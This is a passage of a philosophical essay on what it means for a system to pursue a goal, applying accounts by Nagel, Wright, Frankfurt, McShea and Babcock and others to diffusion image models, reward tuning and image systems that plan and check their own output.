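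### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel described goal-directed behaviour by two features. As McShea and Babcock explain them, persistence is the ability to return to a path towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity is the ability to find such a path from many starting points. A thrown ball lacks persistence because it doesn't return to its course after a gust of wind. The bacterium has both features, since it can enter the food trail anywhere and head for the richer end. Nagel's favourite example was an engine's governor, which damps any change in speed.

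The marble easily passes both tests. It returns to the bottom after a flick of the finger and gets there from any point on the rim. To exclude such cases, Nagel required that the parts involved be independent of each other. The load on an engine and the opening of its steam valve can vary separately, so the engine needs a governor to coordinate them. If someone jammed the governor, the engine would race whenever the load fell. In the bowl, the marble's position already determines the force pulling it back, so nobody can disable its return without changing the marble, the bowl or gravity.

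This is a good answer, though it depends on how we divide a system into parts. A critic could call the slope a part and say that flattening the bowl jams it. But flattening the bowl also removes the bottom that the marble was supposed to be pursuing, whereas an engine with a jammed governor can still run too fast or too slow.

Goals whose objects don't exist cause a different problem for the behavioural account. The explorers looking for El Dorado kept getting back on course after fevers and rapids, but an observer who tracked only where they tended to go would conclude that their goal was the upper end of a river. A defender of the account can reply that they would have left the river if a guide had pointed inland, and stopped if they had found the gold. These facts about behaviour do point to El Dorado. But so many of them depend on what the explorers had heard and believed that it is hard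 to see what could make them all true except an idea of the city.

### Behaviour that occurs because of its results

The American philosopher Larry Wright, writing in the 1970s, asked why the behaviour occurs at all. On his account, a piece of behaviour B is for the sake of a goal G if two conditions hold:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

A rat that turns left in a maze because left turns have led to food meets both conditions. If an experimenter moves the food to the right, the rat will eventually turn right. The marble meets only the first condition. If the experimenter puts a ridge halfway down the bowl, so that rolling straight down no longer leads to the bottom, the marble will still roll straight down and stop against the ridge. Gravity and the slope explain its movement, whether or not it reaches the bottom.

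The two conditions don't require explanations by purpose to be metaphorical, although Babcock and McShea read Wright as treating them as largely so. A left turn can literally occur because of what left turns tend to produce, even if the rat hasn't decided anything.

The second condition lets in some odd cases. Christopher Boorse, one of Wright's critics, imagined a gas leak that knocks out the person who would otherwise repair it. The leak continues because it tends to keep him unconscious, but no one would say it was leaking in order to do so. Defenders can add a requirement, such as a history in which behaviour of that kind was selected or learned for its results, which the rat has but the leak doesn't.

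A behaviour's history also explains why a dog digs for a bone that is no longer there. Digging where it buried something generally tends to produce a bone, and that is why the dog digs. History can't explain the search for El Dorado in this way, because paddling up the Orinoco has never tended to bring anybody there. The explorers paddled because they believed it would. Wright's account handles goals that learning or evolution has put in place, but it seems to need beliefs and desires to explain the pursuit of a goal that nobody has ever reached.

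### Frankfurt's spider

Harry Frankfurt started from the difference between what a creature does and what merely happens to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry retells his example of a spider walking across a table. The spider directly controls the movements of its legs, and those movements have the purpose of getting it from one place to another. If a draught blew the spider across the table with its legs waving, it wouldn't be walking. The lecture notes *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* quote his view that people show the same contrast. If so, the contrast can't depend on anything that spiders lack, such as deliberation. Some human behaviour also fits this, as when a person's fingers work a sweet wrapper loose while she is paying no attention to them.

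The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Frankfurt, what matters is whether a movement is guided as it happens. The excited painter's desire caused the blot when her hand jerked, but nothing was guiding her hand. A spider's walking is guided, since its other legs compensate when a foot slips.

The marble has no separate mechanism ready to compensate for slips, so on this account it isn't guiding itself. Frankfurt also distinguished guidance by a creature from guidance by a mechanism inside it. A person's pupils widen usefully in dim light, but the person doesn't widen them. This distinction is easy enough to apply to a spider and its legs, but much harder to apply to a machine, where we may have no settled idea of which processes belong to the whole. Missing objects pose little difficulty, because a spider is still guiding itself when it steers towards the corner where a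 fly used to be. But we can't tell from the steering alone whether its goal was the fly or the corner.

But spiders may have intentions, in which case they aren't an example of goals without them. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?*, from the same lecture series, describes the jumping spider *Portia labiata*, which hunts a spider that spits. It takes a long detour to avoid the spit and attacks from behind. In experiments with *Portia*, the only route to the prey led down to the floor and up one of two poles. The notes also quote the philosopher Buehler, who thinks that many animals, very likely including spiders, control their behaviour flexibly without intentions that involve concepts. The argument probably doesn't depend on *Portia*, since it needs only one creature that steers itself without planning, and a house spider crossing a table is a fair candidate.

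### Guidance from outside

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, and his colleague Gunnar Babcock accept persistence and plasticity as the marks of goal-directed behaviour, but they want to explain how anything achieves them. They propose what they call field theory, in which guidance always comes from outside. A goal-directed thing moves within a larger physical structure, the field, which turns it back wherever it strays.

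*Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) uses the dung beetle as one of its examples and describes it on three levels. The beetle itself is on the middle level. It has taken a ball of dung from a pile and has to roll it away before other beetles steal it. A straight line is the best way to avoid circling back to them, but the ground is rough and the ball keeps veering off. The Milky Way is on the level above and gives the beetle a fixed direction in the night sky. The beetle's nerves and muscles are on the level below and turn a change in what it sees into a change in how it pushes.

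The beetle can correct its heading after a stumble because the band of stars is still where it was, which accounts for persistence. The stars are also visible from any side of the pile, which accounts for plasticity. Babcock and McShea cite an experiment in which researchers fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky. Those beetles lost their way, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight lines. The nerves and muscles carry out each correction, but by themselves they hold no information about which way is straight ahead. This explanation includes no plan or thought of the destination.

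It is less clear that the stars supply the goal. They would guide a beetle back towards the pile equally well, so something else must make it head away. Babcock and McShea discuss a similar case, an organism that moves towards light at one stage of its life and away from it at another because a gene has switched. They answer that this involves two goal-directed systems, with light guiding the movement and some larger chemical field inside the organism probably guiding the switch. They may well be right, but then light alone doesn't determine what the organism is after.

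McShea and Babcock count the marble as goal-directed because gravity guides it to the bottom, but only minimally so, because it has no further levels inside it. A beetle has many, along with parallel systems for finding mates, steering round obstacles and regulating its body. McShea and Babcock would even let us say that the marble "wants" to get to the bottom, with the quotation marks signalling a huge difference in complexity, not a metaphor. A hurricane also counts, as does rain that a sloping bank directs into a lake. The theory excludes, for example, an old mechanical watch, which stays slow until somebody resets it, but includes a watch that corrects itself using the time from a phone.

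Critics have called this too broad. Babcock and McShea reply that the concept of a field is no more permissive than the concept of a mechanism. The comparison is fair, but nobody relies on the word "mechanism" to tell things that pursue ends from things that don't. Anyone who wants the theory to make that distinction will find that it includes rain among the things that pursue ends.

The theory handles missing objects better, because only the field has to exist. Sea turtles use the earth's magnetic field to find the beach where they hatched, and it would presumably lead them to the same place even if the beach were gone. To explain a search for El Dorado, McShea and Babcock would have to turn to their account of wanting. They suggest that a desire is a field in the brain, larger and longer-lasting than the thoughts it steers. A man on his way to post a letter may stop to chat or run from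 a dog, but the desire persists and guides him back to his errand. On this account, intention is one elaborate kind of goal-direction, not the source of all the others. They admit that the proposal is speculative and lacks positive support.

### Goals and self-maintenance

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, set a much stricter standard for having a goal. Many scientists have described goals as attractors, the states that a system settles into from a range of starting points, such as the bottom of a bowl for a ball rolling inside it. Barandiaran and Rama object that if a goal were merely an attractor, the chief goal of every living creature would be to die, and nothing could ever miss its goal, because its goal would be wherever it ended up.

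Error requires a standard, and one account bases that standard on self-maintenance. A living body must keep rebuilding itself to survive. A heart that pumps badly is malfunctioning because the rest of the body depends on its pumping, just as the heart depends on the rest of the body. Barandiaran and Rama extend this account from organs to behaviour. Using a habit strengthens it, which makes the animal more likely to repeat it. An animal's habits also support one another, forming a network that can thrive or break down. The animal's particular goals matter because of their place in that network.

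They then list three requirements for goal-directed behaviour. First, it must begin in relation to the goal. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note wasn't walking down the street in order to find it, though she does bend down in order to pick it up. Second, while it lasts, the behaviour must be able to adjust to disturbances or switch to other means. Third, success should lead to something else, and failure to another attempt, a new method or a change of aim. Their main example is a party guest who wants ginger ale and tries the fridge, the pantry, a shop and finally a café. A faulty washing machine that repeats its cycle for ever is persistent in a way, but the state of the clothes has no effect on what it does.

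The marble fails these tests because being stopped short by a ridge has no consequences for it. The account also allows for goals whose objects are missing. Barandiaran and Rama mention a migrating bird that still heads for a breeding ground that climate change has ruined, and a musician who trains for a concert hall that no longer stands. Each is drawn to the place by how their behaviour is organised, so the pull can continue after the place is ruined or gone.

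Infants make a well-known mistake at 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. Then the experimenter hides it at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A. The infant is plainly pursuing the toy, but has failed to coordinate the reach with that goal.

None of this requires an intention in the sense of a commitment to a plan, and Barandiaran and Rama say that the standards behind behaviour need not be explicitly encoded anywhere. Yet on their view, most machines have no goals of their own. A machine's failure typically has no consequences for the machine, and the goal it failed to meet was attributed to it by its designers. Their view agrees with the strict view about the thermostat, but for a different reason, which is that the thermostat has no stake in the temperature, whether or not it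 has anything like a thought.

People can pursue goals that threaten their survival, as hunger strikers do. Barandiaran and Rama can explain this because, on their account, a person's behaviour maintains an identity as well as a body, and a hunger strike may preserve the identity while harming the body. But the more broadly identity is defined, the less obvious it is that only living things could have one. A machine whose routines depended on one another to continue might have one too.

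### The cost of separating goals from intentions

Every account here except the strict one allows a goal without an intention, and even the strict one may require only a want. The accounts have different drawbacks. Field theory gives up the distinction between the marble and the beetle, while Barandiaran and Rama draw a firm line but exclude the thermostat and the homing torpedo. Wright and Frankfurt exclude the marble with less serious drawbacks. Wright's account covers only behaviour with the right sort of history, unless it also appeals to beliefs, and Frankfurt leaves us to decide when guidance belongs to the whole creature.

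Feedback, combined with Nagel's independence condition and a stored standard, seems to be the best compromise for simple cases. It counts the thermostat and the bacterium as pursuing goals, and it excludes the marble. The thermostat's 20 degrees came from its owner, but where a goal came from is a separate matter from whether something now pursues it. A soldier may get his goal from an order, and a thermostat will hold a room at 20 degrees for weeks after its owner has died. Calling this the thermostat's goal doesn't imply that the thermostat cares about the room or chose the number. The search for El Dorado is harder to explain without intention, since it is hard to see how anything could pursue a city that never existed without an idea of it.

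Whether an image model pursues a goal therefore depends on whether anything in it corrects the picture, and towards what.

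## Does an image model pursue a goal when it makes an image?

Something in a diffusion model does correct the picture. At every step of a run, the network outputs an estimate of the noise in the half-made picture, and that estimate amounts to a direction in which to change it:

∇_x log p_t(x | c) ≈ −ε_θ(x, t, c) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

The term p_t(x | c) on the left side is the probability of x among training pictures with the caption c after the program has added noise to them up to step t. The symbol ∇_x stands for a list of slopes, one for each number in the picture, which together give the change that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. The right side is the negative of the noise estimate for the picture x at step t with the prompt c, divided by the weight that the mixing rule gives to noise at that step.

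*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the exact identity behind this approximation. Many combinations of a clean picture and noise could have produced x. The slope equals the average noise across those combinations, divided by the same weight and with its sign reversed. This defines an arrow at every possible picture. The formula uses "≈" because a trained network only approximates the average. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) gives the version with a prompt.

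Even if the arrows lead to a plausible picture from almost anywhere, that may not make the picture a goal, since a marble also follows a slope. A small example may help us decide.

### A picture made of one number

Suppose a picture consisted of a single number, +1 for six tigers and −1 for five. Suppose also that people write careless captions, so a quarter of the training pictures captioned "six tigers" really show five. (I.e. all the data here are invented.)

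At a step where ᾱ is 0.64, the mixing rule multiplies the original by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6. Suppose a run has reached x = 0.5. The noise would be (0.5 − 0.8)/0.6 = −0.5 if the original were +1 (six tigers), and (0.5 + 0.8)/0.6 = 2.17 if it were −1 (five tigers). The noise follows a bell curve, so −0.5 is about nine times as likely as 2.17. Pictures of six are also three times as common as pictures of five, which brings the odds to about 28 to 1 in favour of six. Averaging the two noise values with those odds gives −0.41. The direction is therefore 0.41/0.6, or about +0.7, towards six tigers.

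The same calculation works for other values, and for a later step where the picture is nearly clean:

| Current value | Direction at a noisy step (ᾱ = 0.64) | Direction at a nearly clean step (ᾱ = 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | +3.3 | +13.0 |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | −5.7 |
| 0.5 | +0.7 | +5.7 |
| 2 | −3.3 | −13.0 |

At the noisy step, every arrow leads towards one region, a little below 0.8. At the nearly clean step, there are two such regions, near +0.96 and −0.96, with a divide just below zero. A run at −0.5 is pushed weakly towards six tigers early on, but towards five later. Until a run settles on one count, the fresh noise in each update can carry it either way. With exact estimates and small enough steps, three quarters of runs would end at six tigers and a quarter at five, the same proportions as in the training pictures.

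### Disturbing the picture

Plasticity is easy to show, because a run with a different seed has a different random start and still usually produces a plausible picture. Testing for persistence requires disturbing a run, for example by adding noise halfway through and then resuming.

In a well-known early demonstration, *SDEdit*, Meng, He and colleagues (2021) took a user's rough picture in coloured strokes, added a moderate amount of noise, and ran the denoising loop from that level instead of from pure noise. The loop produced a realistic picture with roughly the same layout. Adding more noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the strokes. Starting between 30% and 60% of the way up the noise scale worked well for reasonable strokes. A blank white canvas needed more noise because even the nearest realistic picture is very different from it.

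Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added noise to photographs for part of a 1,000-step process, then denoised them with a model that takes no prompt or class label. They compared the original and denoised versions of 10,000 photographs using an image classifier's internal activations. After a little noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. When they added noise for about half the steps, the chance that a picture still belonged to its original class suddenly dropped to nearly random. With more noise, a leopard could come back as a butterfly with the same colours and black spots.

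A follow-up paper, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024), found that the changes come in correlated chunks in both text and images. Parts of a picture change together, and the result can still be a coherent picture of something.

These disturbances help show what the goal could be. If it were to restore the leopard, the process would start to fail at about the halfway point, but it would still be succeeding if the goal were a plausible picture of some animal or object. The one-number example behaves similarly. Near the end of a run, moving the number from 0.9 to 0.5 still leads back to six tigers, but moving it to −0.5 leads to five.

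However, the experimenters also set the step number to match the noise they had added. A thermostat corrects for an open door without such help, and the arrows in the one-number example would also correct a knock without it. A real network might do worse, because a picture with the wrong amount of noise for its step is unlike anything in training, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the learned directions can be sensitive away from the data.

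### What would the goal be?

Solving the mixing rule for the clean picture turns the direction into a more familiar formula:

direction = (√ᾱ_t · x̂_0 − x) / (1 − ᾱ_t)

Here x̂_0 is the clean picture that the current noise estimate implies. This is the thermostat's rule, K · (r − y), with the half-made picture as the current temperature and a scaled estimate of the finished picture as the setting. Unlike the thermostat's setting, which stays at 20 when the room cools, x̂_0 changes with the picture. The process is like a thermostat that has settings of 15 and 25 and works towards whichever is nearer.

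Even so, a run seems to meet the conditions that let a thermostat have a goal. The half-made picture feeds back into the network at each step, and the weights and prompt together act as a stored standard. The correcting part is independent of what it corrects, since someone could stop the network and leave the noisy picture as it was. A marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl has no separate correcting part to switch off. Barandiaran and Rama would disagree that a run meets the conditions for having a goal, because the loop stops after its last step however the picture looks and success or failure leads to nothing further, but their criterion also excludes the thermostat.

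So a run plausibly has a goal in the modest sense, which is to reach a picture that is likely given the prompt, whether or not it shows six tigers. In the invented data, a quarter of the pictures with that caption show five tigers, so a run that ends at five may be a success by that standard. A model that always drew six would match those data worse. Yue and Vance's results with planted grids fit this account, since the model they tested largely repainted the wrong kind of object but made no comparable correction to a wrong number.

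Even "some likely picture" is slightly oversimplified. Ho and Salimans point out that guided estimates need not climb any single score, and the same is true of the unguided arrows. The sampler also adds noise as it goes, so it doesn't simply climb to the most probable picture.

Guidance pushes the picture towards the prompt, so it could be seen as supplying the missing goal. *Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it as a first-order step towards satisfying the prompt. This push raises, at least roughly, the probability that a picture like this one would have that caption. If people sometimes write "six tigers" under pictures of five, a picture of five partly satisfies the prompt in this sense. Strong guidance would probably make five rarer in the example, because the caption fits six better. But somebody chooses the strength, and with guidance set to zero the same weights produce a plausible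 picture of anything. The goal therefore belongs to a run with particular settings, and the weights contain no single goal.

### Field theory and the half-made picture

Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control* extends their field theory from goals to agency, with examples that include sunflowers, dung beetles and bacteria. Applying the theory to an image model goes beyond these examples and gives an odd result, because the goal-directed thing would be the changing picture, and the network would be the field that guides it. The picture keeps getting back on course because the network gives it a direction wherever it strays, much as a beetle can correct its heading because the sky is still there.

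The comparison is imperfect because Babcock and McShea have in mind physical fields that surround the things they guide, while the network's arrows are spread over an abstract space of possible pictures. If the comparison holds, though, the picture would be the thing with the goal, which is not what people mean when they say "it was trying to draw six tigers."

On Babcock and McShea's account of agency, the network and the picture together may count as an agent. Babcock and McShea compare a swimmer whom a rip current carries out to sea with one who swims out to get away from noisy children. Both move in a goal-directed way, but only the second acts as an agent, because the main fields guiding her are wants inside her own brain. The half-made picture is like the first swimmer, since the network guides it from outside. If we count the network and the picture as one system, both the field and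 the thing it guides are inside that system, as the theory requires for agency. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how many such levels of internal guidance a thing contains, so a sampling loop would presumably have very little. I don't see anything in the theory that settles which boundary is right.

### Being trained for a goal and pursuing it

Training made the model's loss small, but the model doesn't pursue a low loss when it makes an image. The program can calculate the loss only for an existing picture, and when a user asks for tigers there isn't one, so the run has no such loss to lower. Similarly, breeders selected greyhounds that won races, but a greyhound on the track is chasing the lure, and it would chase the lure across a field with no finishing line. Selection for low loss explains why the model changes the image in the direction it does at each step.

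Larry Wright's condition, that the behaviour occurs because of the result it tends to produce, leads to a similar answer. Basic training selects weights for good noise estimates. It never includes a whole generation run, so it can't select them for the finished pictures they lead to.

In reward tuning, by contrast, the program generates whole pictures and a judge scores them. The usual methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a learner observes a state, picks an action according to a rule called its policy, and receives a reward. Denoising fits this pattern if we treat each step as a choice. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture. The action is the next, slightly cleaner picture, which the program samples from a bell curve centred on the network's correction. The reward is the judge's score, which comes only at the end.

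In a simple version, the program shifts the weights after each run in proportion to

(R − b) · Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, t, c)

where R is the score of the finished picture, b is the average score of a batch of runs, and π_θ is the probability density that the policy gave to each step. Suppose four runs for "six tigers" produce five, six, five and seven tigers, and the judge gives 1 for six and 0 for anything else. The average is 0.25. Every step of the successful run gets a weight of +0.75, which makes it more probable next time, and every step of the others gets −0.25. Nobody has to work out which step settled the number. Developers can also tune on a dataset of preferences, which Lai and colleagues cover as another way to align these models with what people like.

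Tuning adds a judge that counts tigers. In the one-number example, tuning would bend the arrows so that more runs ended at +1. It would also satisfy Wright's condition, since the weights are as they are partly because whole runs with similar weights produced high-scoring pictures. A tuned model's run can therefore have a goal that a plain model's run lacks. That goal is whatever earned the high scores, which may not be six tigers if the judge miscounts.

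### Does a reward amount to a desire?

Ashton and Franklin (2022) go further in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, arguing that systems that learn by trial and error, without a model of the world to plan with, show a form of intentionality. They use the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which an agent acts with the intention of bringing about X if it wants X, believes the act might bring about X, and acts because of that belief. The definition doesn't explicitly require planning. These systems have a reward function, so Ashton and Franklin find it plausible that directly rewarding a system for X could make it want X.

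The reward used to tune an image model is part of the training program. Once tuning is over, the developers can delete the judge that gave the reward, and the model will draw exactly as before. This is a problem for applying the argument to a tuned image model and concluding that it wants six tigers because the judge rewarded six tigers. Ashton and Franklin themselves describe a finished policy as static, with each choice made by looking up an action.

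Rewarding a model during tuning could give it a desire, much as a child who gets sweets for tidying her room may come to want it tidy and keep tidying when the sweets stop. But the reward is only a possible cause, so we would still need evidence of the desire. Knowing the reward also wouldn't tell us what the desire was for. If every tuning prompt specified six animals, a judge that rewarded "six" and a judge that rewarded "the number in the prompt" would give identical scores and could produce identical weights.

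The belief is also missing, or at least hard to find. The tuning method above makes successful steps more probable without giving the network a separate estimate of what a step will lead to.

Ashton and Franklin's best support is that people do many habitual things intentionally without deliberating, so a quick, unreflective response need not rule out intention. That seems right, but they rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who thinks that an intentional action must start from a conscious intention or from one that the agent consciously formed earlier. A driver who changes gear without thinking once decided to learn to drive. An image model has no obvious counterpart to that decision, so the comparison with habit leaves out what makes the habit intentional on Schlosser's account.

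### Would the model adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) proposed a test for agency that doesn't depend on finding a desire. In *Discovering Agents*, they define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

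Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, going right succeeds with probability 0.3 and going left with probability 0.7. A mouse that learns about the change and switches sides passes the test. They also vary how icy the floor is, and use the changes in the mouse's behaviour to work out what its goal is and what is only a means to it.

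A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it keeps sending the "heat" signal and the room gets colder. The test is therefore stricter than the feedback account, which requires only that the thermostat bring the room back to the set temperature after someone opens a door.

A frozen image model fails in the same way. If someone rewrote the sampling program to add the estimated noise instead of subtracting it, an agent trying to produce a plausible picture would reverse its estimates to compensate. The network still gives the same estimate for the same input, so the picture gets noisier.

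Changes outside the loop make no difference either. Imagine a printer that removes one tiger from every picture of six and adds one to every picture of five. An illustrator who knew about this would draw five when the customer wanted six. The frozen model would produce the same images as before. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a person about such a change in words, and a user could mention the printer in the prompt. But a plain image model might just add a printer to the picture.

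The answer changes if we include the process that made the model. Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently to control a cooler instead of a heater. They also count a reinforcement learning process as an agent, though generally not the frozen policy it produces. Similarly, reward tuning gives the training process a kind of agency with respect to pictures, but generally doesn't give it to the frozen model. If the judge saw only the printed pictures, tuning would favour runs that drew five tigers for "six". Basic training wouldn't adapt like this, because its loss doesn't depend on what finished pictures do.

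The test may demand too much, since a person wearing goggles that swap left and right will at first reach the wrong way for her cup even though she still wants it. The natural reply is that she would learn in time, which an image model with frozen weights never does. The result also depends on how someone models the system, and Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the variables used to model it.

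### Measuring how goal-directed it is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. Following Dennett, they treat a system as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps to predict what it does. For a single choice, their measure comes to

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n)]

Here π is the system's actual policy, D is what it does, S is what it observes and n is the number of options. U is the utility, which measures how well an outcome meets the supposed goal. The comparison policy π_β favours options with higher utility, more strongly as β increases. The measure is the accuracy of π_β at the β that best predicts the behaviour, minus the accuracy of a random guess.

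In their version of the mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction scores −0.50 and a random guess scores −0.69, so the mouse gets the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 0.69, and one that moved at random would get 0.

The same numbers apply to a simplified image model. Suppose half the prompts specify five tigers and half specify six, and the model can only draw five or six. If it draws the specified number 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 for matching the prompt. If it always draws five, it scores 0 for matching the prompt but 0.69, the maximum, for the goal of drawing five.

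That second score shows a pitfall in the method. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic policy gets the top score for some utility defined over its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative. The same applies to measuring an image model against its pixels. The researchers recommend measuring against other outcomes, and including the instruction in the target when a system takes instructions.

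Their experiments also show that a hard target provides more evidence than an easy one. In a small grid world, a policy optimal for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8, and one optimal for reaching either of two scored 21.4. By this reasoning, plausibility would be a good candidate for a run's goal, because random steps would almost never produce anything like a photograph. The score would be hard to calculate for a real image model, though. MacDermott and colleagues expect that the computation may be intractable for systems with very many dimensions.

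MacDermott and colleagues' measure also doesn't directly test whether a model would adapt. It covers behaviour only in the circumstances where that behaviour is measured, and they leave changed circumstances to future work. We can still apply it to the printer that swaps five and six. The simplified model keeps drawing the requested number 80% of the time, so the printed picture is right only 20% of the time. Its score for getting the printed number right is still 0.19, because the measure scores reliably missing a target as highly as reliably hitting it. A signed version, which they mention, would give −0.19. An illustrator who knew about the printer and always drew the other number would score +0.69.

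## Do planning and self-checking give an image system goals of its own?

An illustrator can look at her printed work and change her next drawing. A single run of an image model doesn't include this kind of review, but many image systems now add it by using a language model to control image generation.

OpenAI's developer documentation says that its main language model, such as GPT-5.5, automatically revises the prompt before a picture is made, and that by default the image model chooses whether to make a new picture or edit an earlier one. The Next Web reports that ChatGPT Images 2.0 plans the composition before drawing, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) reports that it can double-check its output. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* documentation says that the Gemini 3 image models generate up to two interim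 images "to test composition and logic", and that developers can't switch this thinking off.

These descriptions don't explain what the checks consist of or how often they catch a mistake. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) mentions only checks meant to prevent harmful pictures, not checks that compare a picture with the request.

*M3* (2026) points out that some systems only rewrite the prompt, so they can't detect errors that remain in the picture. Other systems inspect the picture and redo it. *M3* also describes a training method that relabels prompts to match flawed pictures. This is like Anscombe's detective correcting his list to match a shopper's basket, whereas redoing the picture is like the shopper changing what is in the basket.

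### One system, step by step

Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, built a system from four parts. A generator makes pictures from text, and an editor changes an existing picture according to an instruction. The other two parts, the verifier and the critic, are language models that can also take pictures as input. The system works like this:

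1. The generator makes a first picture from the prompt.
2. The verifier answers questions about the picture with 1 for yes or 0 for no. For a prompt about a corgi and some hills, one question is "Is the number of hills exactly 3?"
3. The critic receives the prompt, the picture, the verifier's answers and its own earlier instructions. It chooses whether to continue editing this picture, go back to the previous one, start again or stop. Unless it stops, it also writes the next instruction.
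4. The editor or generator carries out the instruction, and the loop returns to step 2.

The loop ends when the critic stops it or the budget runs out, and the system outputs the highest-scoring picture. The budget is B = T × M, where T is the number of rounds and M is the number of parallel streams.

Jaiswal and colleagues compared this loop with a simpler method that generates the same number of pictures from different random starts and lets the same verifier pick the best. The simpler method also checks pictures, but it never corrects them. More capable language models then graded the chosen pictures. One test, ConceptMix, counts a picture as solved only if it gets every requirement right. Another, T2I-CompBench, includes a category for numbers, with marks from 1 to 100. These are the results for the hardest ConceptMix prompts and for the number category, using a loop with two streams:

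| Image model | Seven-concept prompts solved: pick the best | Seven-concept prompts solved: loop | Number mark: pick the best | Number mark: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 49.6% | 66.5% | 87.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 55.4% | 63.7% | 84.3 | 94.1 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 51.3% | 61.9% | 88.6 | 93.2 |

A further experiment with Qwen-Image, on a smaller set of difficult prompts, separates the effect of choosing among pictures from that of correcting them. Generating a single picture solved 32.3% of the prompts. Picking the best of sixteen raised this to 52.1%, a gain of about 20 points. Using the same sixteen pictures for two streams of eight rounds, with corrections between rounds, raised it to 69.6%, another 17.5 points.

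The comparison slightly favors the loop, because the budget counts only pictures, not the critic's computing. People also saw a smaller difference than the automatic graders' scores might suggest. Shown pairs of pictures for 150 prompts, they preferred the loop's picture 58.7% of the time. Still, the loop did better with all three image models, so the improvement is probably real. The marks for number measure how well a picture fits the prompt, so we can't use them to work out how often a request for six tigers would produce exactly six.

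### Five tigers in the loop

Suppose the user asks this system for six tigers in the snow, and the first draft shows five. The verifier scores the draft 1 for tigers, 1 for snow and 0 for "Is the number of tigers exactly 6?", an average of 0.67. The critic continues the loop and outputs the instruction "Add one more tiger behind the birch on the left." The editor adds the tiger, the verifier scores the new image 1 on all three, and the critic stops the loop.

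The loop can also go wrong. The verifier might count a stray tail as a sixth tiger, and the loop would stop with only five. Jaiswal and colleagues' instructions to the critic warn that the verifier can miscount, and in one of their examples it failed to notice that a giraffe wasn't heart-shaped. As a precaution against such mistakes, *RAISE* (2026) has its verifier write a caption describing only what is in the picture before it answers the questions. The editor may also be unable to make the change, however clear the instruction.

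The loop keeps "six" in the text as a fixed target, whereas a plain run's target changes with the half-made picture. The difference between six and the current count determines the next instruction, whether or not the correction works. If someone changed the stored number to seven halfway through, the critic's next instruction would presumably be to add another tiger. Like a thermostat, the loop has a setting, a measurement and a correction.

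An image system that plans and checks its work might even pass a version of Kenton and colleagues' test, which a thermostat fails. If the verifier saw only prints from the printer that swaps five tigers and six, a draft with five would pass because it would print as six. A draft with six would print as five, so the critic would call for one more tiger, and the next print would show seven. The critic has its earlier instructions and might infer the swap from them, though it might also run out of rounds.

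The loop can only use the number if the rewritten prompt still includes "six". *Maestro* (2025) has a language model check its rewritten prompt against each of the user's constraints, with a default limit of three, before drawing again. *ImageRSI* (2026) breaks the request into requirements, including counts, and scores the picture against those and the original request. A separate step may examine the rewritten prompt to suggest repairs, but it can't alter the scores, so a picture can't pass just because it matches a bad rewrite.

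### Five dimensions of agency

A system that corrects its counts might still be a poor example of an agent. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues that agency has five dimensions and that a system can be high on one and low on another. Applied to image systems, his account gives roughly this comparison:

| Dimension | One run of a plain image model | The checking loop |
|---|---|---|
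| Goal-directedness: seeking certain states and restoring them | Some, towards a plausible picture | More, and towards the requested number too |
| Autonomy: starting without being asked, and learning | Waits for a prompt and learns nothing during the run | Waits for a prompt, then orders its own retries |
| Efficacy: changing the world without help | Almost none | Low, since it changes only drafts |
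| Planning: taking steps for the sake of later ones | Little, unless reward tuning adds some | Some |
| Intentionality: acting for reasons | None | Doubtful |

Planning and self-checking add least to an image system's autonomy. Dung says that ChatGPT isn't autonomous even in a minimal sense because it starts only when someone prompts it, and the same is true of an image system that plans and checks its own work.

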